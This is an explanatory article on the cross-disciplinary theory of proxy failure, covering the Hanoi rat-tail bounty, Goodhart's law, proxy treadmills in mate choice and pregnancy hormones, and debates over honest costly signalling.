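# Proxy treadmills and proxy cascades: the cross-disciplinary theory of proxy failure

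## Proxy failure: regulators, agents, goals and proxies

Proxy failure is the tendency of a measure to drift away from the goal it stands for once a system starts to reward or select on that measure. A school that depends on its test results will spend more time on the test and may well spend less on the subject. Economists, sociologists, biologists and machine-learning researchers have all described such effects under different names. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), who open *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* with the example of a rat hunt, argue that the same mechanism causes them all, in brains and bird populations as much as in bureaucracies.

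### The Hanoi bounty

In 1902 the French administration of Hanoi feared that bubonic plague would arrive from southern China. Researchers had recently traced the spread of plague to rat fleas, and rats had settled in the new sewers under the French quarter. Some climbed the pipes and came up through the toilets. The historian Michael Vann, who published the story in 2003, found it by chance in the colonial archives at Aix-en-Provence, in a file of about a hundred forms that listed the rats killed each day from April to July. Vann told Gilbert (2018), in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*, that the daily count began at 500 and on one day passed 20,000.

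The administration first hired Vietnamese workers to catch rats in the sewers. Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, which draws on a talk by Vann, reports that it then offered anybody in the city one cent per rat. City hall did not want thousands of corpses at its door, so a tail was enough to claim the money. Tails came in by the thousand, but after about three months officials noticed live rats without tails. They then discovered rat farms in the suburban villages and a smuggling trade that brought in more rats from all over Tonkin, the northern part of Vietnam. Vann explained to Franceschini, in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, that people cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

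The hired catchers killed huge numbers of rats but could not keep up with breeding, since a single pair could produce 35 to 70 young in a year. At that stage the policy was weak, but the count of dead rats was accurate. The tail bounty added a different problem, because paying for tails made their number an unreliable guide to how many rats had been killed.

John and colleagues write that when the programme ended, the owners released their now worthless rats and the population surged. Vann's account to Gilbert doesn't include this ending, which is suspiciously similar to the popular tale of a cobra bounty in colonial Delhi. *Cobra skin and rat tails*, a 2019 column in The Week, found no evidence that the cobra episode took place, though it accepts the rat story as true. Vann told Saigoneer that the French were furious to learn that their spending was increasing the number of rats, and farming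 and smuggling are enough to explain that increase without a mass release.

### Four terms

John and colleagues describe every case of proxy failure with the same four terms. The *goal* is the state of affairs that a system is trying, or behaves as if it were trying, to bring about. In Hanoi, the goal was fewer rats. The *proxy* is an observable output or property of the agents that stands in for the goal, in this case rat tails. The *regulator* is whatever rewards, selects or reinforces on the basis of the proxy, which in Hanoi was the colonial government. The *agents* are whatever the regulator rewards or selects, which in Hanoi were the people who brought in tails.

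These definitions are deliberately wide, as some of the cases in John and colleagues make plain:

| Case | Goal | Proxy | Regulator | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 1902 | Fewer rats | Tails handed in | Colonial government | Residents |
| School testing | Knowledge and skills | Test scores | Government and funders | Teachers and schools |
| Social media | Entertainment, for example | Clicks and time on the platform | The company | Videos and other content |
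| Peafowl | Healthy offspring | The male's plumage | Peahens | Peacocks |
| Addiction | The person's wellbeing | Dopamine signals | The brain circuit that ranks possible behaviours | Neural representations of actions |

The theory requires only that agents have more than one way to produce the proxy and that feedback can favour one way over another. They need not have intentions, so a video in a recommendation system or a pattern of neural activity can be an agent. Attributing goals to systems without minds is contentious; John and colleagues do so as shorthand for how such systems behave. The roles also depend on which part of a system is being considered. The head of a sales department is a regulator to the sales staff and an agent to the company's management.

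A regulator could avoid proxy failure by rewarding the goal itself, but it usually can't because of limits on what it can observe, predict and compare. Nobody could count Hanoi's rats every day, and even a perfect count would not have shown whom to pay.

### Goodhart's law and its relatives

The effect is best known as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, an economist who spent many years as an adviser at the Bank of England. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." A government may notice that some class of financial asset moves with the economy and try to steer the economy by controlling that asset, but, as a page at the University of Cambridge explains, financial institutions can easily devise new kinds of asset. A dialogue on economics from Lancaster University gives the example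 of a government that restricts the sale of rings to slow population growth, although couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying.

Most people quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, written in 1997 about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Others had noticed related effects. Donald Campbell described how test scores become corrupted when schools depend on them. Robert Lucas described how people change their behaviour once policymakers try to exploit an economic relationship. As early as 1940, Robert Merton described how bureaucrats come to treat procedures as ends in themselves.

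### When the pressure arises

None of these statements explains why a measure becomes less reliable when people use it. John and colleagues propose that pressure towards proxy failure arises whenever two conditions both hold.

One condition is that the agents gain or lose by the proxy, whether in money, survival or access to mates. The more they stand to gain or lose, the stronger the pressure. If the officials in Hanoi had counted rat tails only for their own records, without paying for them, nobody would have had a reason to breed rats.

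The other condition is complexity, by which John and colleagues mean that many causal routes lead to the proxy and some bypass the goal. A Hanoi resident could get a tail by killing a rat, by cutting off a live rat's tail and releasing the rat, by raising rats, or by buying them from a smuggler. Only killing local rats helped the city, and that work was dangerous and filthy. Routes that serve only the proxy often seem to be easier.

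John and colleagues also suppose that in more complex systems, the best way to raise the proxy is less likely to be the best way to reach the goal. They concede that nobody has rigorously tested this. They argue that a regulator can allow for only a limited set of circumstances when it chooses a proxy, while the agents keep trying things and the reward steers them towards whatever the regulator missed. A survey of Hanoi before the bounty would not have found the rat farms, because people started them to collect the bounty.

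### How effort shifts

The same paper contains a causal diagram that makes the mechanism easier to follow. It sorts everything that can affect the goal or the proxy into three groups, which John and colleagues label c1, c2 and c3:

- c1 covers causes of the goal that leave the proxy alone. Clearing away the refuse that fed Hanoi's rats would presumably have reduced their number without earning anyone a cent.
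- c2 covers causes of both, such as killing a rat and handing in its tail.
- c3 covers causes of the proxy that do nothing for the goal, such as docking a live rat.

Before anyone attaches a reward to the proxy, c2 makes it a reasonable guide to the goal. The regulator then makes the proxy a target, hoping to get more c2. But agents are rewarded as much for c3 as for c2, and not for c1, so their effort tends to shift towards c3, which may leave less for c1.

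Suppose, for illustration, that a teacher has ten hours a week and spends four on discussion and experiments (c1), five on the part of the syllabus that the test covers (c2) and one on exam technique (c3). An hour of c1 or c2 adds one unit of knowledge. An hour of c2 also adds one mark to the test score, while an hour of c3 adds two marks and no knowledge. The class ends the week with nine units of knowledge and seven marks. If the school then ties pay to marks and the teacher moves the four hours of c1 into exam technique, marks rise from seven to fifteen and knowledge falls from nine units to five, even though the time spent on the tested syllabus hasn't changed. If the teacher moved those hours to the tested syllabus instead, marks would rise to eleven and knowledge would stay at nine. The teacher chooses the damaging option here because an hour of exam technique adds twice as many marks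 as an hour on the syllabus.

In Hanoi, cutting off a rat's tail merely wasted effort that might have gone into killing it, but breeding rats worked directly against the goal. John and colleagues note that the diagram would need an extra arrow from the proxy to the goal, with a negative sign, to represent the case.

### What a claim of failure amounts to

John and colleagues chose the word "failure" by analogy with "market failure", which economists use for markets that still function but fall short. They mean a divergence between proxy and goal that is often only partial. The imaginary teacher's marks, for example, still partly reflect five hours of real teaching. Oliver Braganza, a neuroscientist and the paper's last author, stresses in the University of Bonn interview *What do peacock’s feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023) that the pressure need not make a measure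 useless and that much of the work concerns the forces that limit that pressure. This position is more modest than Goodhart's "collapse" or Strathern's maxim, and easier to defend. It is also harder to refute, since a proxy that holds up well can always be explained by saying that something offset the pressure.

The rat farmers in Hanoi cheated knowingly, but variation and selection can also produce proxy failure without anyone planning it. One example John and colleagues suggest is marsupials that bear more young than they have teats. The newborns must crawl to the mother's pouch and latch on, and the slow ones die. An observer in 1920 counted 18 newborn Virginia opossums competing for 13 teats. If the race serves to pick out healthy young, then speed is the mother's proxy for quality. Yet a weak newborn whose growth has gone into its forearms can beat a healthier one whose body has developed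 evenly. John and colleagues give no figures on how often this happens, so the case is better treated as an illustration than as evidence.

A claim of proxy failure is also unclear unless it names the goal. The tail bounty failed the colonial government but served a villager with a rat farm, and Vann tells the episode as one in which supposedly powerless people outsmarted the powerful. The officials wanted fewer rats in order to prevent plague, so the rat population was itself a proxy. Vann told Franceschini that the authorities eventually found it more effective to impose quarantine and burn the belongings and homes of the sick. Neither measure depended on counting rats, and both enraged the city's residents. In any hierarchy, one level's proxy tends to become the goal of the level below, so conduct that fails the higher level can still achieve what the lower level wants.

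### Four ways for a proxy to go wrong

Researchers in AI safety usually divide the subject differently, by how the link between proxy and goal breaks. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant drew up the standard classification in 2018, and *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains its four forms with everyday examples. In the regressional form, the proxy matches the goal imperfectly, so the cases that score highest on the proxy tend to disappoint on the goal, as the tallest recruits to a basketball team will not be quite as good as their height suggests. In the extremal form, hard optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where the relationship seen in ordinary cases no longer holds. In the causal form, proxy and goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal, just as carrying an umbrella does not bring rain. In the adversarial form, agents with their own aims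 manipulate the proxy, as the rat farmers did.

### Where the proposal came from

John and colleagues' theory grew out of two separate lines of work. In 2020 the biologists Dakota McCoy and David Haig published a paper on how mothers screen embryos and how animals choose mates. They argued that the signals involved can be corrupted in the same way as exam grades, and they described the resulting contest between the two sides. Braganza came to the problem by studying science. Researchers had complained since the 1960s that samples in some fields were too small to give accurate results, and selection by publication record seemed to be a key reason why nothing changed. Braganza modelled the choice of sample size in 2020 and published a general theory of competition by proxy, called "proxyeconomics", in 2022. Braganza told the University of Bonn that reading McCoy and Haig's paper had shown that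 the same principle was at work in biology.

McCoy and Braganza then joined Yohan John, a computational neuroscientist, and Leigh Caldwell, who works on cognitive economics. Their synthesis appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, online in 2023 and in print in 2024, with about twenty commentaries and a response. They believe they were the first to apply the idea to the brain. They acknowledge that the existing mathematical models each belong to a single field and that it is unclear what a formal model of the common mechanism would look like.

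John and colleagues also describe three patterns that appear when proxy failure occurs over time or across several levels. In a proxy treadmill, a term coined by McCoy and Haig, agents repeatedly exploit a proxy and the regulator raises, changes or replaces it in response. In a proxy cascade, selection at the top of a hierarchy limits how far the proxies at lower levels can drift. Proxy appropriation is the use of a lower-level proxy failure to serve a higher-level goal, as when a dieter chooses an artificial sweetener because it tastes sweet without the calories that sweetness usually signals.

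## The proxy treadmill: repeated exploitation and correction

In Hanoi, residents exploited the tail bounty and the government eventually dropped it. Many regulators don't have that option. A peahen has to choose a mate, and an employer has to hire somebody. When agents learn to exploit the proxy, such a regulator keeps selecting but changes the terms, and the agents adapt again. McCoy and Haig described this proxy treadmill in *Embryo Selection and Mate Choice*.

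One of their examples is automated accounts on Twitter. Detection software looks for signs that an account belongs to a human. Bot builders learn to imitate those signs, so the software needs new ones. The old signs remain in use because a bot that stopped imitating them would be caught at once, so both the bots and the software become more cumbersome.

### Instability, escalation and elaboration

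John and colleagues name three hallmarks of a treadmill. *Instability* means that the contest doesn't reach a lasting equilibrium, because agents keep finding new ways to produce the proxy. *Escalation* means that agents produce more of the same proxy and the regulator demands more of it. *Elaboration* means that the proxy itself changes or the regulator adds new proxies.

McCoy and Haig illustrate the difference with imaginary birds whose females prefer red males, because only a healthy male can make much red pigment. Some males then evolve feather structures that make the same pigment look 25% redder. Females could respond by requiring 25% more redness, which is escalation. They could also start to judge males by how vigorously the males dance, which is elaboration. Even then, the preference for red may remain, although redness is now only a weak sign of health. McCoy and Haig call such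 a leftover preference "aesthetic residue".

The sea lamprey is a real example of this sequence. Its larvae release a chemical that migrating adults follow. In McCoy and Haig's interpretation, males began to produce the same chemical, which attracted females. Females could then use the amount to judge a male's size and condition, and males evolved to produce up to 8,000 times as much. Small males have disproportionately large livers, where they make the chemical, and produce more of it. The females' sense of smell has meanwhile changed so that they can tell the males' signal from the larvae's.

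### Arms races and runaway selection

Hanoi's bounty was a single proxy that residents exploited. It would have become a treadmill if officials had then, say, required whole rats with a certificate of where each was caught, and residents had forged the certificates.

John and colleagues specify that the contest in a treadmill is over a signal and how the other side interprets it. This also distinguishes a treadmill from an arms race between predators and prey. Gazelles may evolve to run faster because cheetahs do, but cheetahs don't use a gazelle's speed as a proxy for something else.

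The relation to runaway selection, which Ronald Fisher described in 1930, is less clear. Suppose some females prefer long tails. They mate with long-tailed males, and their offspring tend to inherit both the long tail and the preference for it. Since long-tailed sons attract more mates, the preference spreads along with the tail. Both can keep increasing even if tail length is unrelated to a male's health.

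John and colleagues treat Fisher's process as a special case of the treadmill, in which the trait and the preference are inherited together. A treadmill in general does not need that link. They write that in mate choice it needs only a conflict of interest between low-quality males and choosy females. But runaway selection is then an awkward special case, because it can happen without such a conflict. The males need not differ in quality, and the females' standard rises because daughters inherit their mothers' taste, not because the old standard has stopped working. Runaway selection clearly involves escalation, but it involves exploitation and correction only if tail length was once a guide to something else.

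### Hormones in early pregnancy

McCoy and Haig's main case is human pregnancy. They cite estimates that at least 22% of human embryos, and perhaps more than 70%, die in the first month after conception. They argue that some of this loss is selection by the mother's body. A mother who loses a poor embryo early can soon conceive again and invest in a better one, but each embryo does better if it survives. The "test" an embryo must pass is a set of physiological conditions for the pregnancy to continue, and involves no conscious choice.

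After an egg leaves the ovary, the follicle that held it turns into a temporary gland, the corpus luteum, which makes progesterone to maintain the lining of the womb. The corpus luteum depends on luteinizing hormone (LH) from the mother's pituitary gland. *The inadequate corpus luteum* reports that progesterone falls sharply when doctors withdraw LH. Without a pregnancy, the corpus luteum soon fails and the womb sheds its lining. An implanting embryo prevents this by releasing chorionic gonadotropin (CG), the hormone that pregnancy tests detect. CG acts on the same receptor as LH and keeps the corpus luteum working until the placenta can make enough progesterone, at around seven to nine weeks.

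The history of this arrangement has to be reconstructed, but the genes provide good evidence of how it began. The review *Genomics and genetics of gonadotropin beta-subunit genes* traces CG to an LH gene that was duplicated 55 to 35 million years ago, in the common ancestor of monkeys, apes and humans. Lemurs, lorises and tarsiers, which branched off earlier, have no CG, according to *Evolution of Placental Hormones*. The new hormone also had a longer tail than LH. *Unconventional Actions of Glycoprotein Hormone Subunits* traces the tail to the deletion of a single DNA letter, which removed the signal to stop building the protein.

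McCoy and Haig propose that the contest then went as follows:

1. Embryos that made CG could keep the corpus luteum alive even when the mother's LH fell, and so bypassed whatever screening had existed before. McCoy and Haig compare this to a student who forges an A+ on a report card.
2. Mothers' bodies came to require much more hormone. The amount of CG now became a useful proxy, because an embryo has to be able to build proteins and attach sugars to them in order to make it.
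3. Some embryos acquired ways to raise the level of CG without being any healthier, and these spread.
4. Mothers' requirements rose again.

There are two lines of evidence for step 3. One is that CG lasts much longer in the blood than LH. McCoy and Haig give a half-life of 21 to 25 minutes for LH and 11 to 462 hours for human CG, depending on the study, and they attribute the difference to CG's tail. At a constant rate of production, the amount of a hormone in the blood settles at a level proportional to its half-life. Going from 25 minutes to 11 hours would therefore raise the level about 26-fold without any increase in production. Horses evolved a CG with a similar tail independently of primates, and their LH disappears from the blood 5.7 times faster than their CG. Because the same change occurred twice, it is less likely to be an accident.

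The number of sugar chains on the molecule also seems to have risen in stages. *New discoveries on the biology and detection of human chorionic gonadotropin* reports three chains of one type on the LH of primates such as lemurs, five on the CG of New World monkeys and six on orangutan CG.

The other evidence is the number of CG genes, which is three in rhesus macaques, six in humans and possibly about 50 in gorillas. More copies could mean more hormone, but the count is only a rough indicator. According to *The evolution and genomic landscape of CGB1 and CGB2 genes*, only four of the six human copies code for CG's distinctive part. In other primates, many copies are inactive in the placenta.

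Levels of hCG in human pregnancy are high. The table combines figures from two clinical reviews, *hCG* and *β-Human Chorionic Gonadotropin Dynamics in Early Gestational Events*, with measurements from 8,065 women in the Generation R Study, published in *Reference ranges and determinants of total hCG levels during pregnancy*.

| Stage | CG in the mother's blood (IU/L) |
|---|---|
| Not pregnant, before menopause | Up to 3 |
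| Expected date of the missed period | About 50–100 |
| Week 9 of pregnancy | Median about 75,500; 95% of women between 24,300 and 125,900 |
| Week 20 of pregnancy | Median about 17,400 |

In the first weeks the CG level doubles every 1.4 to 2.1 days. McCoy and Haig see these "heroic" concentrations as the result of a long history of grade inflation. But the peak may be weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it comes in weeks 9 and 10, when the placenta has largely taken over from the corpus luteum. The peak can therefore hardly be the level needed to keep the corpus luteum alive. CG also has other functions, such as stimulating the growth of immune cells in the womb.

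If the history is right, CG levels have escalated enormously, but they are still an informative proxy. Twelve days after doctors transfer an embryo in fertility treatment, the median CG level in viable pregnancies is 126 IU/L, and levels below 76 are associated with early loss.

### A different explanation for the same hormones

Nobody can measure the hormones of extinct primates, so steps 2 and 4 are inferred from living species. The amount of LH needed to maintain a pregnancy doesn't rise steeply in mammals that lack CG, which is one piece of evidence for these steps. But *Selfish evolution of placental hormones* (Keegan and Patten, 2022) shows that much of the same evidence could have arisen without mothers testing embryos.

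The genes for the distinctive parts of LH and CG are next to each other on human chromosome 19, so they are usually inherited together. A version of this stretch of DNA could make a mother produce less LH and an embryo produce more CG. If a mother has one copy of this version and the father has none, about half of her embryos will inherit it. Those embryos can make up for her shortage of LH, while the others tend to be miscarried. This version can therefore spread even if it benefits neither mothers nor their offspring.

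Keegan and Patten work out when a new version of the stretch will spread. Let *t* be the extra risk of death for an embryo that fails to inherit the stretch, relative to siblings that do. Let *s* be the proportion by which carrying it reduces a mother's lifetime number of viable offspring. A rare new version spreads if *t* > 2*s*. If every embryo without it dies (*t* = 1), it can spread as long as carriers lose less than half their potential offspring. Since a woman who miscarries early can soon conceive again, the actual loss may be much smaller.

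On this account CG is not a proxy for quality, so there is no treadmill. Under both explanations, embryos should gradually take over the production of the hormone, but the explanations differ on whether the early losses serve the mother. Many miscarried embryos have abnormal chromosomes, which suggests useful screening, but many embryos in general have them too. Settling the matter would require knowing whether women lose more pregnancies than would be best for their own reproduction, and Keegan and Patten admit that this is very hard to measure.

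The receptor for LH and CG may offer a more practical test. Because its gene is on chromosome 2, it is not inherited together with the hormone genes, so Keegan and Patten's mechanism can't explain changes in it. McCoy and Haig predict that the part of the mother's receptors that binds such hormones will have evolved quickly to resist the embryo's influence. Evidence of this rapid evolution would favour a contest between mother and embryo as the explanation. Keegan and Patten accept that both processes may have occurred.

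### Why a poor proxy can persist

One might expect regulators to drop a proxy once it stops being informative. John and colleagues give three reasons why they may not.

The most interesting one is that whoever abandons the proxy first is at a disadvantage. A peahen that ignores tails and picks a healthy male with a short one will tend to have short-tailed sons, whom other peahens will reject as long as they still prefer long tails.

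McCoy and Haig compare this to grade inflation. As average grades rose across American universities, Princeton adopted a policy of grade deflation in 2004. No comparable university followed, and Princeton dropped the policy in 2014. Critics had argued that low grades could hurt its students' job applications and that some prospective students were choosing other universities.

A university that tightens its grading alone can put its students at a disadvantage. Suppose two universities have equally able students and each gives an A to 60 out of every 100, then one cuts this to 35. An employer who interviews only A students will now interview 60 of every 100 from one university and 35 from the other, although an A from the stricter university is stronger evidence of ability. If both had cut to 35, neither university's students would have been at a disadvantage, and the employer would have had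 better information. The disadvantage arises only if people outside the university don't allow for its stricter grading.

Unlike tails and hormones, grades have a ceiling. Once most students have an A, selectors can't ask for a higher grade and need other ways to tell candidates apart. Universities that add extracurricular activities to their admissions criteria are elaborating the proxy because they have little room left to escalate it.

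Another reason is slack, since a regulator that faces little competition or selection isn't forced to correct its mistakes. The remaining reason, which the biologists Marian Dawkins and Tim Guilford pointed out in 1991, is that better information may not be worth the time and risk of getting it. A female who inspected each male thoroughly might choose better, but the time and risk could outweigh the benefit. In that case relying on a poor proxy is sensible, and the proxy is a failure only by comparison with information that was not worth gathering.

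### Are tails and teats failures at all?

In a commentary printed with John and colleagues' article, the ecologist Peter Nonacs argues that runaway selection is not an example of proxy failure. A peahen's evolutionary goal is to have more grandchildren than other peahens, and healthy sons who can't attract mates won't provide any. A large, bright tail predicts that a son will attract mates, so it is an accurate proxy for her goal. Nonacs also reverses the usual explanation, arguing that the link between tail and preference evolves because the tail is a good guide to reproductive success.

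In their reply, John and colleagues call this view completely valid but maintain that no single goal is the correct one. They imagine a second population of peafowl on another island, where a predator catches every peacock with an above-average tail. Those birds would waste less on display and be fitter on average. A trait that wins mates for individual males may therefore leave the whole population worse off, and might even contribute to its extinction.

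The island example shows that runaway selection can be harmful, but the proxy there fails the population, not the individual choosing a mate. John and colleagues themselves describe "the good of the population" as a contentious goal. For the peahen, Nonacs's objection holds whenever runaway selection is really under way. The tail can still fail her as a guide to health, if the preference originally served to select for health.

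The other disputed case is the marsupial race for the teat. Northern quolls, small Australian carnivores, have eight teats but can give birth to as many as 17 young. In one litter that McCoy and Haig mention, every newborn that failed to get a teat had disappeared within 12 hours. Nonacs points out that a female newborn is a future mother, so she gains nothing by winning a teat with oversized forearms if she then dies before she can breed. Selection should favor the best compromise between winning and surviving, and Nonacs concludes that mother and newborn have exactly the same goal.

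John and colleagues answer that a newborn has to win the race before it can become anything else. They add an argument from the economist Robert Frank. If all newborns could agree to halve the size of their forearms, the same ones would win and all would save energy, but a newborn that did so alone would fall behind.

Robert Trivers, a biologist, gave a further reason to doubt that the goals are the same in his 1974 theory of conflict between parents and offspring. Suppose a weak newborn has a 50% chance of growing up if it gets the last teat, and a full sibling has an 80% chance. The mother does better if the sibling wins. But a rare gene in the weak newborn has only a one-in-two chance of being in the sibling too, so on average 0.5 copies of it survive if the weak newborn wins and 0.4 if the sibling does. Selection can therefore favour traits that help the weaker animal win, against the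 mother's interest, even though females that win will be mothers later.

That makes proxy failure possible in marsupials but doesn't show that it happens. McCoy and Haig raised the case in 2020 as an open question. To answer it, researchers would have to test whether newborns with relatively large forearms win teats more often and then grow up less healthy than their speed would suggest.

### Does the treadmill make systems more complex?

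John and colleagues argue that treadmills help drive the growth of complexity in living things and societies. Each correction gives agents something new to exploit, which leads to another correction. They see the same process in academic metrics and business regulation, where companies find ways around the rules and governments write more rules. They don't claim that treadmills are the only cause. In biology, for instance, complexity can also build up through mutations that don't affect survival.

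Repeated exploitation alone does not explain growing complexity. Escalation produces a longer tail or a larger dose of hormone, and replacing one proxy with another produces turnover. Complexity grows only if regulators add new criteria faster than they drop old ones, so the argument depends heavily on the first-mover disadvantage and the other reasons for persistence.

The history of CG shows that the process can also reverse and make the system simpler. New World monkeys inherited the same duplicated gene as humans, but their original LH gene has stopped working, and the single remaining CG gene does both jobs.

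McCoy and Haig suggest several comparisons to test the idea. If treadmills cause elaboration, species with more exaggerated signals should tend to have more kinds of signal. Where very few males succeed in mating, females should rely on more independent signs of quality. Signals that honestly reflect health, such as red pigment, should often be accompanied by traits that merely enhance them. Harris (2024), in *The determinants of proxy treadmilling in evolutionary models of reliable signals*, sorts existing models by whether their assumptions should produce a treadmill.

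Correlations of this kind would not be enough, since a species might have many signals for other reasons, such as the need to be recognised by its own kind. The theory also requires exploitation to come before the new criterion. Biologists can sometimes infer that order from family trees of related species. It should be easier to establish for human institutions, which keep dated records. A researcher could count how many amendments to a tax code closed a loophole that people were already using, how many had some other purpose, and how many old provisions the legislature repealed. If most new provisions had nothing to do with avoidance, the treadmill would explain little of the code's length, however many loopholes people had found.

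## Honest signals: when cost keeps a proxy reliable

A proxy treadmill continues only if agents gain from exploiting the proxy. If they lose more by faking than they gain, the proxy can stay informative for a long time, even when agents and regulator want different things. Biologists call a signal honest if it remains informative about the quality it is meant to indicate. Economists and biologists separately worked out what keeps signals honest. Many biologists came to believe that honest signals have to be wasteful, and much of the debate since has been about whether that is true.

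### From job applicants to peacocks

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence modelled an employer who can't observe how able job applicants are but can see how much education they have. Education doesn't raise productivity in this model, but it still separates able applicants from the rest if the less able have to spend more money, time and effort to get it, so that only the able find it worth getting. Without that difference, everyone would get the same education and the employer would learn nothing from it.

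Two years later the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle. A long train makes it harder for a peacock to survive, so a peahen can infer that a male that has survived with one is of high quality. But her sons inherit the burden as well as the quality, and several models failed to show that choosy females would benefit overall, as Penn and Számadó (2019) recount in *The Handicap Principle*. Richard Dawkins objected that, by Zahavi's logic, selection should favour males with one leg and one eye.

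In a 1977 letter, Zahavi suggested instead that males adjust their display to their own condition, and that a display of a given size costs a male in good condition less. Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, built a mathematical model of this kind of signalling and declared Zahavi's major claims "vindicated". John Maynard Smith, one of Zahavi's main critics, then publicly apologised to him at a Royal Society meeting.

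In Grafen's main example, a male's fitness is *pʳ* × *qᵃ* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025, *A general signalling theory*). The first factor is his reproductive success, where *p* is how females respond to him and *r* is a constant. The second is his chance of survival, where *q* is his quality, between 0 and 1, and *a* is how much he advertises.

If one male has a *q* of 0.7 and another has a *q* of 0.5, an extra unit of advertising multiplies the better male's chance of survival by 0.7 and the poorer male's by 0.5. To offset this, the better male needs about 43% more reproductive success and the poorer one needs 100% more. If the extra unit brings in 60% more, only the better male gains.

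### A worked example

Suppose a chooser gives a prize worth 6 to any agent whose signal reaches a threshold. The chooser wants to reward strong agents but can observe only the signal. Each unit of signal costs a strong agent 1 and a weak agent 3.

At a threshold of 4, a strong agent spends 4 to win a prize worth 6, so it gains 2. A weak agent would have to spend 12 for the same prize, so it stays out. At a threshold of 2 the weak agent breaks even, and at anything lower it profits from faking. Above 6, even strong agents stay out. Any threshold above 2 and below 6 therefore separates the two types. A threshold of exactly 6 also separates them if strong agents, who only break even there, still choose to meet it.

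Suppose weak agents find an easier way to make the signal, and their cost per unit falls from 3 to 1.2. If the chooser keeps the threshold at 4, weak agents can meet it at a cost of 4.8 and gain 6, so the chooser can no longer use the signal to tell the types apart. Only thresholds above 5 work now, so the chooser has to ask for more of the same signal, which is escalation. If the weak agents' cost falls to 1, no threshold works, because any signal worth sending for a strong agent is equally worth sending for a weak one. The chooser then has to find another signal, which is elaboration.

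More generally, let *V* be the value of the prize, and let *c*ₛ and *c*𝓌 be the costs per unit for strong and weak agents. The threshold *T* must satisfy *V*/*c*𝓌 < *T* ≤ *V*/*c*ₛ. Such a threshold exists whenever the weak agents' cost is higher, however small the costs are. A strong agent must spend at least slightly more than *V* × *c*ₛ/*c*𝓌, which depends on the ratio of the costs and not on their size.

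| Cost per unit (strong / weak) | Thresholds that separate the types | Least a strong agent must spend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 3 | Above 2, up to 6 | Just over 2 |
| 0.5 / 1.5 | Above 4, up to 12 | Just over 2 |
| 1 / 1.2 | Above 5, up to 6 | Just over 5 |
| 1 / 1 | None | – |

In the second row, the cost of the signal has fallen by the same proportion for all agents. They produce twice as much of it, spend as much as before, and the signal is just as informative. In the third row, the cost has fallen only for weak agents, and strong agents have to spend more than twice as much to stand out.

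The pregnancy hormone CG may have followed the pattern of the second row, if its longer life in the blood meant that both healthy and poor embryos could maintain a given level by producing less of it. That could help explain why CG is still informative after so much escalation.

### Does honesty need waste?

In the worked example, waste itself does not make the signal reliable, contrary to what Zahavi came to argue. With the original costs, a threshold of 5.5 picks out strong agents no better than a threshold of 2.1, and it raises their signaling cost by 3.4.

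Penn and Számadó argue that Grafen's model doesn't support the claim either. In it, males stay honest because of the cost a poor male would incur by exaggerating, which honest males never incur. The cost of an honest signal is neither necessary nor sufficient for its honesty. If signaling cost strong agents nothing and weak agents still 3 per unit, a threshold of 2.1 would separate the two types, and no one would incur any cost. If signaling cost both types 1 per unit and the threshold were 5, everyone would signal at a high cost and the chooser would learn nothing.

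Honest males in Grafen's model do incur a cost. Penn and Számadó attribute this to a separate assumption, that the lowest-quality signallers incur no cost at equilibrium. This assumption excludes cases where better males signal at no cost or benefit from signalling. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (2023) uses more general assumptions and finds that honest signals can be stable even when they have no cost or benefit the signaller.

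A difference in benefits can also keep a signal honest, even when the costs are equal. Suppose begging costs every chick in a nest 1 per unit, but a meal is worth 6 to a hungry chick and 2 to a well-fed one. A parent that feeds only chicks whose begging exceeds 2 will feed the hungry ones, because begging that much costs a well-fed chick more than the meal is worth to it.

There is also some experimental evidence, though it comes from people. Számadó and colleagues describe an experiment in which players were randomly assigned to be receivers or signallers of high or low quality. Signallers asked for a resource with a weak or strong signal, and receivers granted or refused it. The experimenters varied whether the strong signal cost high-quality players money, cost them nothing or earned them money. Separately, they varied whether switching to the strong signal had no consequences, reduced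 everyone's payoff equally, or reduced it more for low-quality players. Signals were honest whenever switching reduced low-quality players' payoffs more, even if high-quality players earned money by signalling. Costly signals without that difference were not honest.

This is good evidence that people don't send or believe signals based on cost alone. It can't show what animals give up to signal, because the experimenters set the payoffs.

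### What remains of the handicap principle

Defenders of costly signalling theory can accept most of this. Biernaskie and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the theory is, at its core, about the potential cost of faking, whether or not honest signallers bear any cost. By that definition, the worked example is a costly signalling model. Penn and Számadó object that continuing to call this a "handicap" encourages people to keep looking for waste. To that extent the dispute is about terminology, but it has affected research. Biologists spent decades measuring how much energy displays use, which doesn't show whether a low-quality male would lose more by copying a high-quality one.

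A more substantial reply is that honest signals can be costly because they are easy to fake. Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018), in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, start from the size a trait would have if no other animal saw it. If better males would have larger traits even then, the trait can become an honest signal. Their model predicts the most exaggeration where a poorer male would lose little by matching a better one, because better males must then exaggerate their traits more to distinguish themselves. The third row of the table follows the same logic. A very costly honest signal may therefore be close to failing.

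*The balance model of honest sexual signaling* (Fromhage and Henshaw, 2022) explains costly signals without treating them as handicaps. Fitness is roughly mating success multiplied by survival, so a lopsided investment does badly. Suppose a male divides 10 units of resources between signaling and survival, and his fitness is the product of the two amounts. He does best with 5 and 5, for a fitness of 25, whereas 8 and 2 gives only 16. A male with 6 units does best with 3 and 3, for a fitness of 9. If he copied the richer male's signal of 5, he would have 1 unit left for survival and his fitness would fall to 5. When each male chooses the split that is best for himself, the size of his signal therefore reveals how many resources he had.

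This also explains why males with larger ornaments often live longer, even if ornaments are burdens. People with big houses tend to have big cars for a similar reason, although money spent on one can't be spent on the other.

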